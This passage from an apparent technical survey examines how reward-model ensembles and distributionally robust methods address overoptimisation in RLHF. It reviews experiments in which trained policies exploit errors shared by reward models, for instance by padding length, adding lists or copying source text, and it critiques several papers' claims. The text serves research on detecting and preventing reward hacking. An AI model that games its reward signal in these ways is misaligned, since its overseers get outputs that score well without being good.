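Restricting the adversary to the members of an ensemble protects the policy only if at least one member gives a bad response a low score. If every member overrates padding, the combined reward will too, whether it uses the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty. Experiments since 2023 show that members do disagree about some of the errors that training exploits, especially those caused by noisy labels or randomness in training. They mostly share errors that come from the comparisons themselves or from a common base model. A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons can be good without showing which kind of error it has.

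### Five reward models and random mislabelling

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic test, recreated Gao and colleagues' gold-reward experiment with open models that are tiny by current standards. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, the policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble consisted of five proxies trained on the same 46,000 prompts, differing only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. In a second version, a quarter of the labels were wrong, to imitate the rate at which human annotators disagree.

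With best-of-$n$ sampling and $n$ up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single proxy by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% (70% in the abstract) when they were noisy. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, but the mean overoptimised on noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. A single proxy needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which substantially reduced its gold reward.

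The next table helps show how much of this comes from using the disagreement and how much comes just from averaging five models. It gives how often the gold model scored an ensemble's responses above a single proxy's when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

| Proxy size | Optimisation | Mean of five | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-$n$ | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
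| 1.3 billion | Best-of-$n$ | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-$n$ sampling, averaging provides most of the benefit. In reinforcement learning, the variance penalty adds seven or eight points to the win rate, though win rates vary by about three points depending on which single proxy is the opponent.

Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the five ensemble members' scores. On noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold while the policy trained on the mean score, so the policy was moving towards responses that the members disagreed about. With a variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. The 20% figure is weaker evidence than the first, because training against the variance will lower it whether or not the responses are good.

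This experiment suits ensembles unusually well. Random mislabelling adds noise to the ranking without biasing it towards any particular kind of response. The labels also can't contain a systematic human mistake, because the gold model defines which responses are good. If the gold model scores long answers higher, for example, the experiment counts them as better.

### Errors that survived the ensemble

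Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and which part of the pretraining data each model saw. They fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. A "pretrain ensemble" combines five reward models with different pretraining seeds, while a "finetune ensemble" combines five that started from the same pretrained model.

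The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At 3 billion parameters, they averaged 71.4% on TL;DR, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, their top choices differed more than half the time. A model's top choice also got higher scores from models with the same pretraining seed than from models with a different one. Some of a reward model's errors therefore come from its base model, and fine-tuning that base again with a new seed reproduces them.

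Reward models also disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled responses from the policy every 2,000 steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell most under a weak KL penalty, and it was lower between models with different pretraining seeds than between models that shared one.

The extra diversity improved results. In best-of-$n$ sampling on TL;DR, the win rate against the starting policy was 85.3% for an average single reward model, 87.3% for a finetune ensemble and 90% for a pretrain ensemble. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the evaluation with PaLM-2-Large, a language model that had not been trained on them. PaLM-2-Large also rated the ensembles above single models, and it significantly preferred pretrain to finetune ensembles on TL;DR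 but not on the dialogue task. Its ratings showed more deterioration during reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's had, apparently because the larger reward model had learned some of the same errors as the ensembles it was judging.

The choice of combination rule mattered less than in Coste and colleagues' experiment. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse. Conservative rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on TL;DR. This may be because taking the minimum helps when ensemble members err at random, as they do with scrambled labels, but helps little when they make the same errors.

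Eisenstein and colleagues then examined what policies wrote after training on the mean of a pretrain ensemble. On the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the comparison data contained a list. After training, about half of the policy's answers did. On TL;DR, the length of the summaries doubled, as did the longest run of characters they shared with the original post. Annotators had favoured slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both preferences. The third task used labels for factual consistency instead of preferences. There the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes it easier to avoid false statements.

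Policies trained on individual members drifted in the same directions, so Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the members shared these errors. The evidence on lists is a little more mixed, because only three of the five policies ended up producing lists in about 50% of their outputs. A more cautious rule than the mean might therefore have caught some of that error.

### Where shared errors come from

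Suppose member $i$ gives response $y$ the score

$$r_i(y) = r^*(y) + b(y) + \varepsilon_i(y),$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $b$ is the error that all members have in common, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the member's own error, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The spread across members measures $\sigma$ and contains no information about $b$. With five members, the minimum lies $1.16\sigma$ below $r^* + b$ on average, so it removes the overestimate only if $b$ is below $1.16\sigma$. If the shared error is 1 point and $\sigma$ is 0.2, the minimum still overrates the response by about 0.77.

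Ensemble members trained on the same comparisons share an error whenever annotators slightly prefer some feature and the policy can produce far more of it than they saw. In the earlier answer-length example, each extra word adds an average of 0.02 points to the members' scores, with a standard deviation of 0.001 across members. For a response $L$ words longer than anything in the data, the average score therefore rises by $0.02L$ and the standard deviation by $0.001L$. Taking the minimum of five members' scores reduces the reward per extra word only from 0.02 to about 0.019. A penalty on the standard deviation would need a multiplier above 20 to stop the policy from writing more. A penalty of half the variance stops it only at 20,000 extra words.

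Eisenstein and colleagues give a similar explanation. Earlier research found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected examples but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy into those distant regions, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Eisenstein and colleagues expect dropout and epistemic neural networks to have the same weakness.

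A shared base model adds another source of error, which is easiest to see when it is frozen and each member is only a linear output layer with weights $\theta_i$. The score gap between two responses is then

$$r_i(y_1) - r_i(y_2) = \theta_i^\top\big(\phi(y_1) - \phi(y_2)\big).$$

If the base model gives a true answer and a fluent false one the same features $\phi$, this gap is zero for every possible $\theta_i$, so even a thousand output layers would all score the two answers equally. Fine-tuning the base model can separate the features, but members that start from the same base will often succeed and fail on the same pairs of answers.

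Pretraining ensemble members with different seeds reduces the errors they share from pretraining, but not the errors they learn from annotators' tastes, which are the same whichever model learns them. The heads in Yan and colleagues' ensemble share both kinds of error, and they also take their training targets from a single earlier reward model. Fisch and colleagues instead varied how often the longer response was preferred in each member's training data, which turned part of a shared error about length into disagreement between members.

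### Adapters and averaged weights

Pretraining five base models takes a lot of compute, so most later work has tried to get diversity in ways that take less. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai et al., 2023) trains several small adapters on one base model, with an additional term to make them differ. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on a mixture-of-experts reward model, cites an earlier comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters prevented reward hacking better than ensembles of linear output layers. This fits the argument about frozen features, because adapters, unlike output layers, can change the features.

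A diversity term has to make the ensemble members' scores differ on the responses the policy will later produce. Giving the adapters different weights doesn't guarantee this. A LoRA adapter adds the product of two small matrices, $BA$, to a weight matrix. Replacing $B$ with $BR$ and $A$ with $R^{-1}A$, for any invertible $R$, changes both matrices but leaves every score the same.

Weight averaging, the method of *WARM* (Ramé and colleagues, 2024), avoids the cost of running an ensemble by averaging the parameters of several fine-tuned reward models into one. For linear output layers on the same features, this is identical to averaging their scores:

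$$\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_i \theta_i\Big)^{\!\top} \phi(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \theta_i^\top \phi(y).$$

For whole networks, averaging is an approximation that works when the members are close together. It can cancel the members' individual errors $\varepsilon_i$, but it does not change $b$. It also discards the spread, so a cautious rule can no longer be applied.

Weight averaging also rules out the kind of diversity that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues, which came from pretraining with different seeds. Two networks pretrained this way may compute similar things with their internal units in a different order, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated units. They point out that work on LoRA ensembles and weight averaging had varied only the fine-tuning.

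### How much do retrained reward models vary?

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) reports large disagreements among ten reward models trained on the same set of roughly 50,000 comparisons. Across four groups of benchmark prompts, the variance of the ten scores for a preferred response ranged from about 3 to 14. The variance of the gap in score between the preferred and rejected responses was also substantial, so the models differ by more than a constant offset.

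The paper calls these reward models independently trained, but its appendix describes ten linear output layers on one frozen Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. By the argument above, they can't disagree about anything that the base model fails to represent. A good part of their disagreement could also be left over from random initialisation. The output layers trained for half an epoch at a very low learning rate, so each weight could move by only about 0.01 in total, and common initialisations give weights of roughly that size or larger. Variance in the score gaps can also be large when the rankings agree. If one output layer doubled the scores of another, for example, the two would still rank every pair identically. The paper doesn't report how often the ten disagree about which response is better, which would be more useful than the variance.

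The method in the paper uses the variance $\sigma^2(x,y)$ to set the strength of the KL penalty separately for each response:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\hat r(x,y) - \sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big].$$

Banerjee and colleagues state that, with strength $\beta$, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\hat r/\beta\sigma^2)$. That can't be right when the variance differs between responses, because the formula would depend on the reward's arbitrary zero point. Take two responses with equal scores, equal reference probabilities and variances of 1 and 4, and let $\beta = 1$. The stated formula gives the more certain response 50% of the probability if both score 0 and 95% if both score 4. The error is in the proof, which divides the objective by $\sigma^2$ inside the average. Solving the problem directly gives

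$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat r(x,y) - \nu}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)} - 1\Big),$$

where $\nu$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The more certain response now gets 74% at any common score. The training objective itself is unaffected, and it does favour certain responses.

The theory also assumes that each response's error is random, centred on zero and independent of the others. Under that assumption, Banerjee and colleagues prove that using the variance lowers the chance of falling below the reference policy in a simplified version of the problem. But the assumption sets $b$ to zero everywhere, and whether $b$ is zero is what one would want to know about an ensemble.

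In six of the seven settings that Banerjee and colleagues tested, a large language model gave an interval for how much a diverse population would like a text. Training used a random draw from that interval as the reward, and the midpoint counted as the true reward, so the noise was unbiased by construction and its variance was known. Only the seventh setting used the ten output layers. There, GPT-2 was the policy, and a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters provided the true reward. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with each method in each setting, far more than is usual in this field.

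The variance-weighted penalty made training outcomes more predictable. The variance of true reward among the 80 policies fell by a factor of 2.5 to 9, while the mean reward did not change significantly in any setting. With GPT-2, the share of policies that did worse than the reference fell from 29% to 5%. The paper reports a significant reduction in this share in all seven settings, with $p$-values below 0.05. For the three smallest reductions (48% to 41% in one setting and 29% to 24% in two), however, a standard test on 80 policies per method gives $p$-values of about 0.2.

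A stronger overall penalty could be a simpler explanation for much of this. In the objectives as written, ordinary PPO has a penalty weight of 1 and the new method has a weight of $\sigma^2$, which is about 33 for an interval 20 points wide. A policy under a penalty that strong stays near the reference policy, so its results will vary less. When Banerjee and colleagues narrowed the reward range from 1–100 to 1–10, the variance ratio fell from 4.5 to 1.8, as we would expect under either explanation. Testing a constant penalty with the same average strength would separate the two, but the main results don't include that control.

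### The side-by-side comparison

In *RewardUQ*, the February 2026 comparison described earlier, a Bayesian final layer did best in most settings, but what that means depends on how the paper measures success. Each method gives every response a reward interval, and a prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. With $a$ for accuracy, $C_T$ for the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and right, and $C_F$ for the share on which it is confident and wrong, the ranking score is

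$$\frac{C_T}{a + 0.2(1-a)} - \frac{C_F}{(1-a) + 0.2a}.$$

A reward model that is right 80% of the time and confident about half of its correct predictions scores 0.42 if it is also confident about a tenth of its errors. If it is instead confident about half of its errors, it scores 0.20, although its accuracy is the same.

Calibration is a separate measurement. A reward model is calibrated if, for example, people choose the first response in 70% of the pairs where it predicts a 70% chance that they will. For base models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, all four methods had an average calibration error below 0.1, and their upper and lower bounds on the preference probability had an error below 0.01. The error for the bounds counts only violations, so even a method whose bounds were always 0% and 100% would have an error of zero. Scores improved less and less as base models grew, which *RewardUQ*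 attributes to overconfidence in larger models.

When the base model was a generic language model, the LoRA ensemble and the dropout method beat both methods that keep the features fixed. This again suggests that much of a reward model's uncertainty lies outside its final layer.

The appendix shows a risk of tuning uncertainty estimates on ordinary comparisons. For two of the ten base models, the settings that scored best on held-out comparisons turned off the penalty that preserves disagreement among the 20 small networks. Held-out pairs resemble the training pairs, so disagreement about very different responses does not improve the score.

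### Calibration before and after optimisation

Held-out calibration is an average over held-out responses, and training a policy changes the weights in that average. If $e(y)$ is the reward model's error on a response and $\mu$ is the distribution of held-out responses, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[e(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\, e(y)\Big],$$

provided that the held-out data include every response the policy produces. Suppose 1% of held-out pairs contain a flattering answer, and the reward model predicts that people will choose it 90% of the time when in fact they choose it 10% of the time. This adds at most 0.008 to the calibration error, well inside the limit of 0.05 that *RewardUQ* used when selecting settings. If training makes half of the policy's answers flattering, the same mistake can contribute 0.40. The rise in lists from 8% to about 50% of dialogue answers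 shows that shifts of this size do happen.

Rare responses may be missing from the held-out data. The best of 12,500 samples is a one-in-12,500 response. If all the held-out responses came from the starting policy, 1,000 pairs would have only about a 15% chance of containing even one response that extreme.

As with target classes, held-out data can reveal errors only on responses like those it contains, and a better fit to that data doesn't guarantee a safer reward model. Among the five proxies that Coste and colleagues trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss was not overoptimised, while others with lower losses were.

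A direct test would measure calibration again on the policy's own responses as training proceeds. The periodic sampling by Eisenstein and colleagues supplies much of the design, but it measured only whether reward models agreed with one another, and finding out whether they are right takes new human judgements. The test could run as follows:

1. Train separate policies against a single member, the mean and the minimum, and save each policy at the same set of KL divergences from the reference policy.
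2. At each saved point, pair the policy's response with the reference policy's response to the same prompt, and ask people who did not supply the training comparisons which is better.
3. Check whether the ensemble's spread over the reward gap is larger on the pairs that it gets wrong.

The third step has to compare pairs from the same checkpoint, because spread and error both tend to grow during training. Across the whole run, they would correlate even if the spread were useless for telling good responses from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues' three-model ensemble failed even this easier whole-run test on TL;DR.

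The most informative number would be the share of pairs with a shared error, where every member prefers the trained policy's response but people prefer the reference policy's. To detect a rise in that share from 10% to 20% with 80% probability, a developer needs about 200 unanimous pairs at each of the two points, if the human judgements are reliable. If each pair gets one annotator who is wrong a quarter of the time, the observed shares become 30% and 35%, and the developer needs nearly 1,400 pairs at each point. Using several annotators per pair would reduce that number, but not if they all share a bias toward long answers.

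The policy trained against the ensemble's minimum score is the hardest case for the ensemble, because training has already steered it away from responses that any one member scores low. The remaining errors will mostly be ones the members agree on.

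## Can the choice be avoided by placing the uncertainty on the data?

Mandal and colleagues keep a single reward model and guard against every data distribution close to the training data. A designer who does this doesn't have to list plausible reward models, but still has to choose a distance between distributions and a radius. Because the method only reweights the comparisons it has, it also can't reveal an error that they all share, or one about responses that none of them contains.

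### Reweighting towards the hardest comparison

Mandal and colleagues apply the worst case twice. They first fit the reward model to the least favourable distribution of comparisons,

$$\min_r \max_{\mathcal{D}:\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\mathcal{D},\, \mathcal{D}_{\text{src}}) \le \rho} \; -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

and then train the policy on that reward model against the least favourable distribution of prompts. The total-variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. With $\rho = 0.2$, the adversary can move up to a fifth of it.

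In practice the adversary works on one minibatch at a time. To raise the average loss as far as possible, it takes weight from the comparisons that the reward model predicts best and gives it all to the one it predicts worst. Here is a batch of five:

| Probability the model gave the recorded choice | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.31 | |
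| Ordinary weights | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Weights at $\rho = 0.2$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Weights at $\rho = 0.4$ | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.99 |

Training then takes its usual gradient step with the new weights. From $\rho = 0.8$ upwards, the model learns only from the fifth comparison.

The batch size affects how strict this is. Over a whole dataset of 400,000 comparisons, $\rho = 0.2$ would put a fifth of the weight on the hardest one. In batches of 16, the size Mandal and colleagues used per processor for reward models, the extra fifth goes to the hardest comparison in each batch, so many comparisons share it. The batched problem is probably more sensible, but it is not equivalent to the problem over the whole dataset.

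Their convergence theorem for the reward model relies on the two problems approaching each other as batches grow, which can fail when hard comparisons are rare. Suppose one comparison in a million has a loss of 1 and the rest have none. The true worst case at $\rho = 0.2$ is about 0.2. But only one batch of 1,000 in every thousand contains the hard comparison, so the average over batches is about 0.0002. (Their theorem for the policy step does assume a minimum probability for every prompt.)

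In the policy step, reweighting the prompts matters only when the model is too small, or the training too short, to do well on all of them. Ordinary RLHF already looks for the best distribution of responses to each prompt separately. A policy flexible enough to find it for every prompt is optimal for every distribution of prompts, so optimizing for the worst-case distribution adds nothing.

Even then, the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores can determine which prompt counts as the worst. If the reward model gives every answer to a legal question −3 and every reply to small talk 2, the legal questions will look like the worst case however well the policy answers them. Subtracting the reference policy's reward would fix this, but the objective doesn't do that.

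### Where the gains fell

Mandal and colleagues trained two small open models, Gemma-2B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference data. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, which checks whether a model scores the better of two responses higher. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the Gemma figures are means of five runs with standard errors.

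| $\rho$ | Gemma, Chat-Hard | Gemma, Reasoning | Gemma, average | Mistral, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 45.0 ± 0.4 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 79.3 |
| 0.1 | 44.3 ± 0.4 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 72.7 ± 0.1 | 77.6 |
| 0.2 | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 0.5 | 78.8 |
| 0.4 | 33.5 ± 3.7 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 61.0 ± 4.0 | 69.1 |
| 1.0 | 32.3 ± 7.5 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 46.4 ± 8.7 | 66.4 |

At the best radius, 0.2, Gemma gained 0.6 points on average, about one standard error. Its gain in reasoning was just under two standard errors. The clearest change was a loss of 2.5 points on Chat-Hard, more than three standard errors. With Mistral, no robust reward model matched the standard one on average.

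The paper's most striking gain, 23.4 points on a mathematics subset (from 47.7% to 71.1%), comes from a single run at $\rho = 0.4$. Over five runs at that radius, reasoning accuracy was far below the standard model's, so this run was unusually good. In the same run, accuracy on each of the six coding subsets changed by about three points or less.

Mandal and colleagues tested the policies on two further datasets, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. With Gemma, robust PPO did best at $\rho = 0.1$, where its score rose from 66.9% to 68.1% on HHH-Alignment and from 59.9% to 61.6% on MT-Bench. Other radii made little difference. With Mistral, the same radius raised the MT-Bench score from 31.3% to 57.8%, but that baseline looks like a failed training run.

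Robust DPO gave the most consistent improvements:

| Training | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, standard DPO | 60.9% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| Gemma, $\rho = 0.4$ | 62.2% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| Gemma, $\rho = 0.8$ | 64.4% | 70.6% | 63.5% |
| Mistral, standard DPO | 69.5% | 75.5% | 67.7% |
| Mistral, $\rho = 0.4$ | 71.5% | 80.6% | 72.1% |
| Mistral, $\rho = 0.8$ | 72.1% | 79.6% | 73.1% |

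Accuracy also rose on Unified-Feedback's own test set, where there is no shift to guard against. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training more on hard comparisons.

None of this tests overoptimisation. On RewardBench, a policy counts as right if it gives a higher probability to the preferred of two existing responses, and the other policy scores seem to use the same measure. A policy could score well on this measure and still write padded answers.

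### Should the hardest comparison count for more or for less?

A comparison may be hard to predict because the data contain too few like it, or because somebody mislabelled it. Giving it more weight helps in the first case and hurts in the second.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) also gives more weight to comparisons with higher loss. One of its two methods uses a KL ball around the training data, which makes the worst-case weight of a comparison with DPO loss $\ell_i$ proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, where a smaller $\tau$ means more caution. If the five losses above were DPO losses, $\tau = 1$ would give the hardest comparison 40% of the weight, as total variation does at $\rho = 0.2$, but would leave the easiest with 11% instead of nothing. At $\tau = 0.1$, the hardest would get 99.8%. The paper's experiments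 use values of $\tau$ as low as 0.005.

Xu and colleagues' other method uses a Wasserstein ball, which lets the adversary move examples to nearby points instead of only reweighting them. They approximate the worst case with a penalty on how sharply the loss changes with the input. Wang and colleagues use the same family of distances for rewards.

They prove that both methods converge to their ideal robust parameters at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO. Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons, rather than four times as many for DPO. The theorem also assumes that the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space under every distribution in the ball. A dataset with no padded answers would violate this assumption.

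In a test with GPT-2, Xu and colleagues trained on preferences that mostly favoured fearful text and evaluated on preferences that shifted towards anger. DPO's performance deteriorated, while both robust methods held steady. Llama models trained with the KL-robust method followed instructions more accurately than those trained with DPO, scoring 74% against 55% with 3 billion parameters and 75% against 62% with 8 billion. But the larger model did worse on multistep reasoning, scoring 36% against 44% with DPO. The results table omits the models' scores before preference training, so robust training may have improved them more than DPO did or only harmed them less.

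*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) does the opposite. Its method, Dr. DPO, targets mislabelled pairs by weighting each comparison in proportion to $e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}$. With $\beta' = 1$, the hardest of the five comparisons gets 8% of the weight and the easiest 29%. The paper describes this as optimising against the worst case, but the formula selects the distribution in the ball under which the recorded choices are most likely. This is a reasonable way to handle bad labels, though it would also give less weight to a minority whose labels are correct.

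### Restricting the uncertainty to the labels

A ball around the whole data distribution lets the adversary emphasise prompts and responses that rarely occur. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) consider this too conservative. They argue that developers control how they collect prompts and responses, whereas human preferences stay uncertain no matter how many comparisons one collects. Their method, DPO-PRO, therefore treats only the preference probability for each pair as uncertain.

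If a share $q$ of judgements favours the first response and the policy favours it too, the worst case replaces $q$ with

$$q - \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)},$$

or zero if that is negative. Here $\rho$ is the radius of a ball in chi-squared distance, so its values aren't comparable with total-variation radii. At $\rho = 0.1$, a preference of 80% becomes 67%, and the reward gap that best fits the pair falls from 1.39 to 0.72. Solving for the best gap shows that any pair between 35% and 65% gets none at all.

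With a single yes-or-no label per pair, $q$ is 0 or 1, so the square root vanishes and DPO-PRO reduces to ordinary DPO. To differ from DPO, it needs several votes per pair or a probability from a model acting as judge. If that model assigns a 95% probability to padding being better, DPO-PRO lowers it only to 88%.

Kim and colleagues tested a small Phi-3 model on UltraFeedback. They flipped a share of the preferences and used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the ground truth. The table shows how often the trained policy's response scored higher than the dataset's preferred response.

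| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.008$ | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.1$ | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

They write that DPO-PRO wins at every noise level on this kind of measure, but both baselines beat it at 30% noise. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, the baselines also beat it without noise.

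Flipping 60% of the preferences reverses the majority on every pair and leaves all the training probabilities between 40% and 60%, where DPO-PRO with $\rho = 0.1$ ideally learns nothing. Learning nothing is a good response to reversed labels, but the result at 60% is then weak evidence that the method can extract a correct signal from noisy labels.

### The radius and the distance

A data ball is easier to state than a class of rewards, because "up to a fifth of the data may change" doesn't require anyone to imagine how a reward model might go wrong. It is harder to identify which fifth will change. If legal questions make up 5% of training prompts and 25% of real use, the two mixtures are 0.2 apart in total variation. But setting $\rho = 0.2$ doesn't specify that the shift is toward legal questions, so the method gives the extra weight to the examples it predicts worst, which may be mislabelled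 and have nothing to do with law.

A developer also cannot measure the distance directly. If every prompt in real use is new, the total-variation distance between those prompts and the training sample is 1, so no total-variation ball with a smaller radius contains them. A Wasserstein ball can include new prompts, but someone must first define how far apart two texts are. Mandal and colleagues mention distances designed for text as an open problem.

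Their experiments don't establish which radius to use either. The best value was 0.2 for Gemma's reward model, 0.1 for PPO and between 0.4 and 0.8 for DPO on most tests, and these values were identified from test-set results. More detailed uncertainty sets need more radii. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) allow separate shifts in the mix of groups, the prompts and the labels, which requires 21 radii for ten groups. They leave the response pairs unchanged because the dataset fixes them, but a trained policy produces new responses.

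### What reweighting can reach

Reward models A and B from the padding example have the same loss on every comparison between a plain answer and a bad one, so no reweighting of such comparisons can distinguish them. The policy then trains on whichever one the fitting procedure finds. The Wasserstein ball also covers answers near those in the data, but a much longer or more flattering answer isn't near any of them.

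Reweighting can help when the data contain correct examples that are too rare. Fisch and colleagues also relied on this when they varied the share of pairs in which the longer response won. The mix of pairs in their training set with a 20% share is a distance of 0.6 from the mix in the subset with an 80% share. But they kept a separate reward model for each mix, whereas Mandal and colleagues fit a single reward model to the worst mix. A designer can therefore use shifts in the data to build a target class.

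The table compares the methods by the failures they address. "Reweighting" means giving hard comparisons more weight, as Mandal and colleagues do.

| Failure | Reweighting | Uncertain labels (DPO-PRO) | Several reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users ask a different mix of questions | Helps if the training data include such questions | No | Only where the reward is also uncertain |
| Correct but rare comparisons contradict a skew in the data | Can help | No | Helps if members learn from different mixes |
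| Random mislabelling | Can make it worse | Can help, given several votes per pair | Helps if members make different errors |
| All annotators make the same mistake | No | No | Only if the designer adds a member without it |
| The policy writes responses unlike any in the data | No | No | Helps if members disagree about them |
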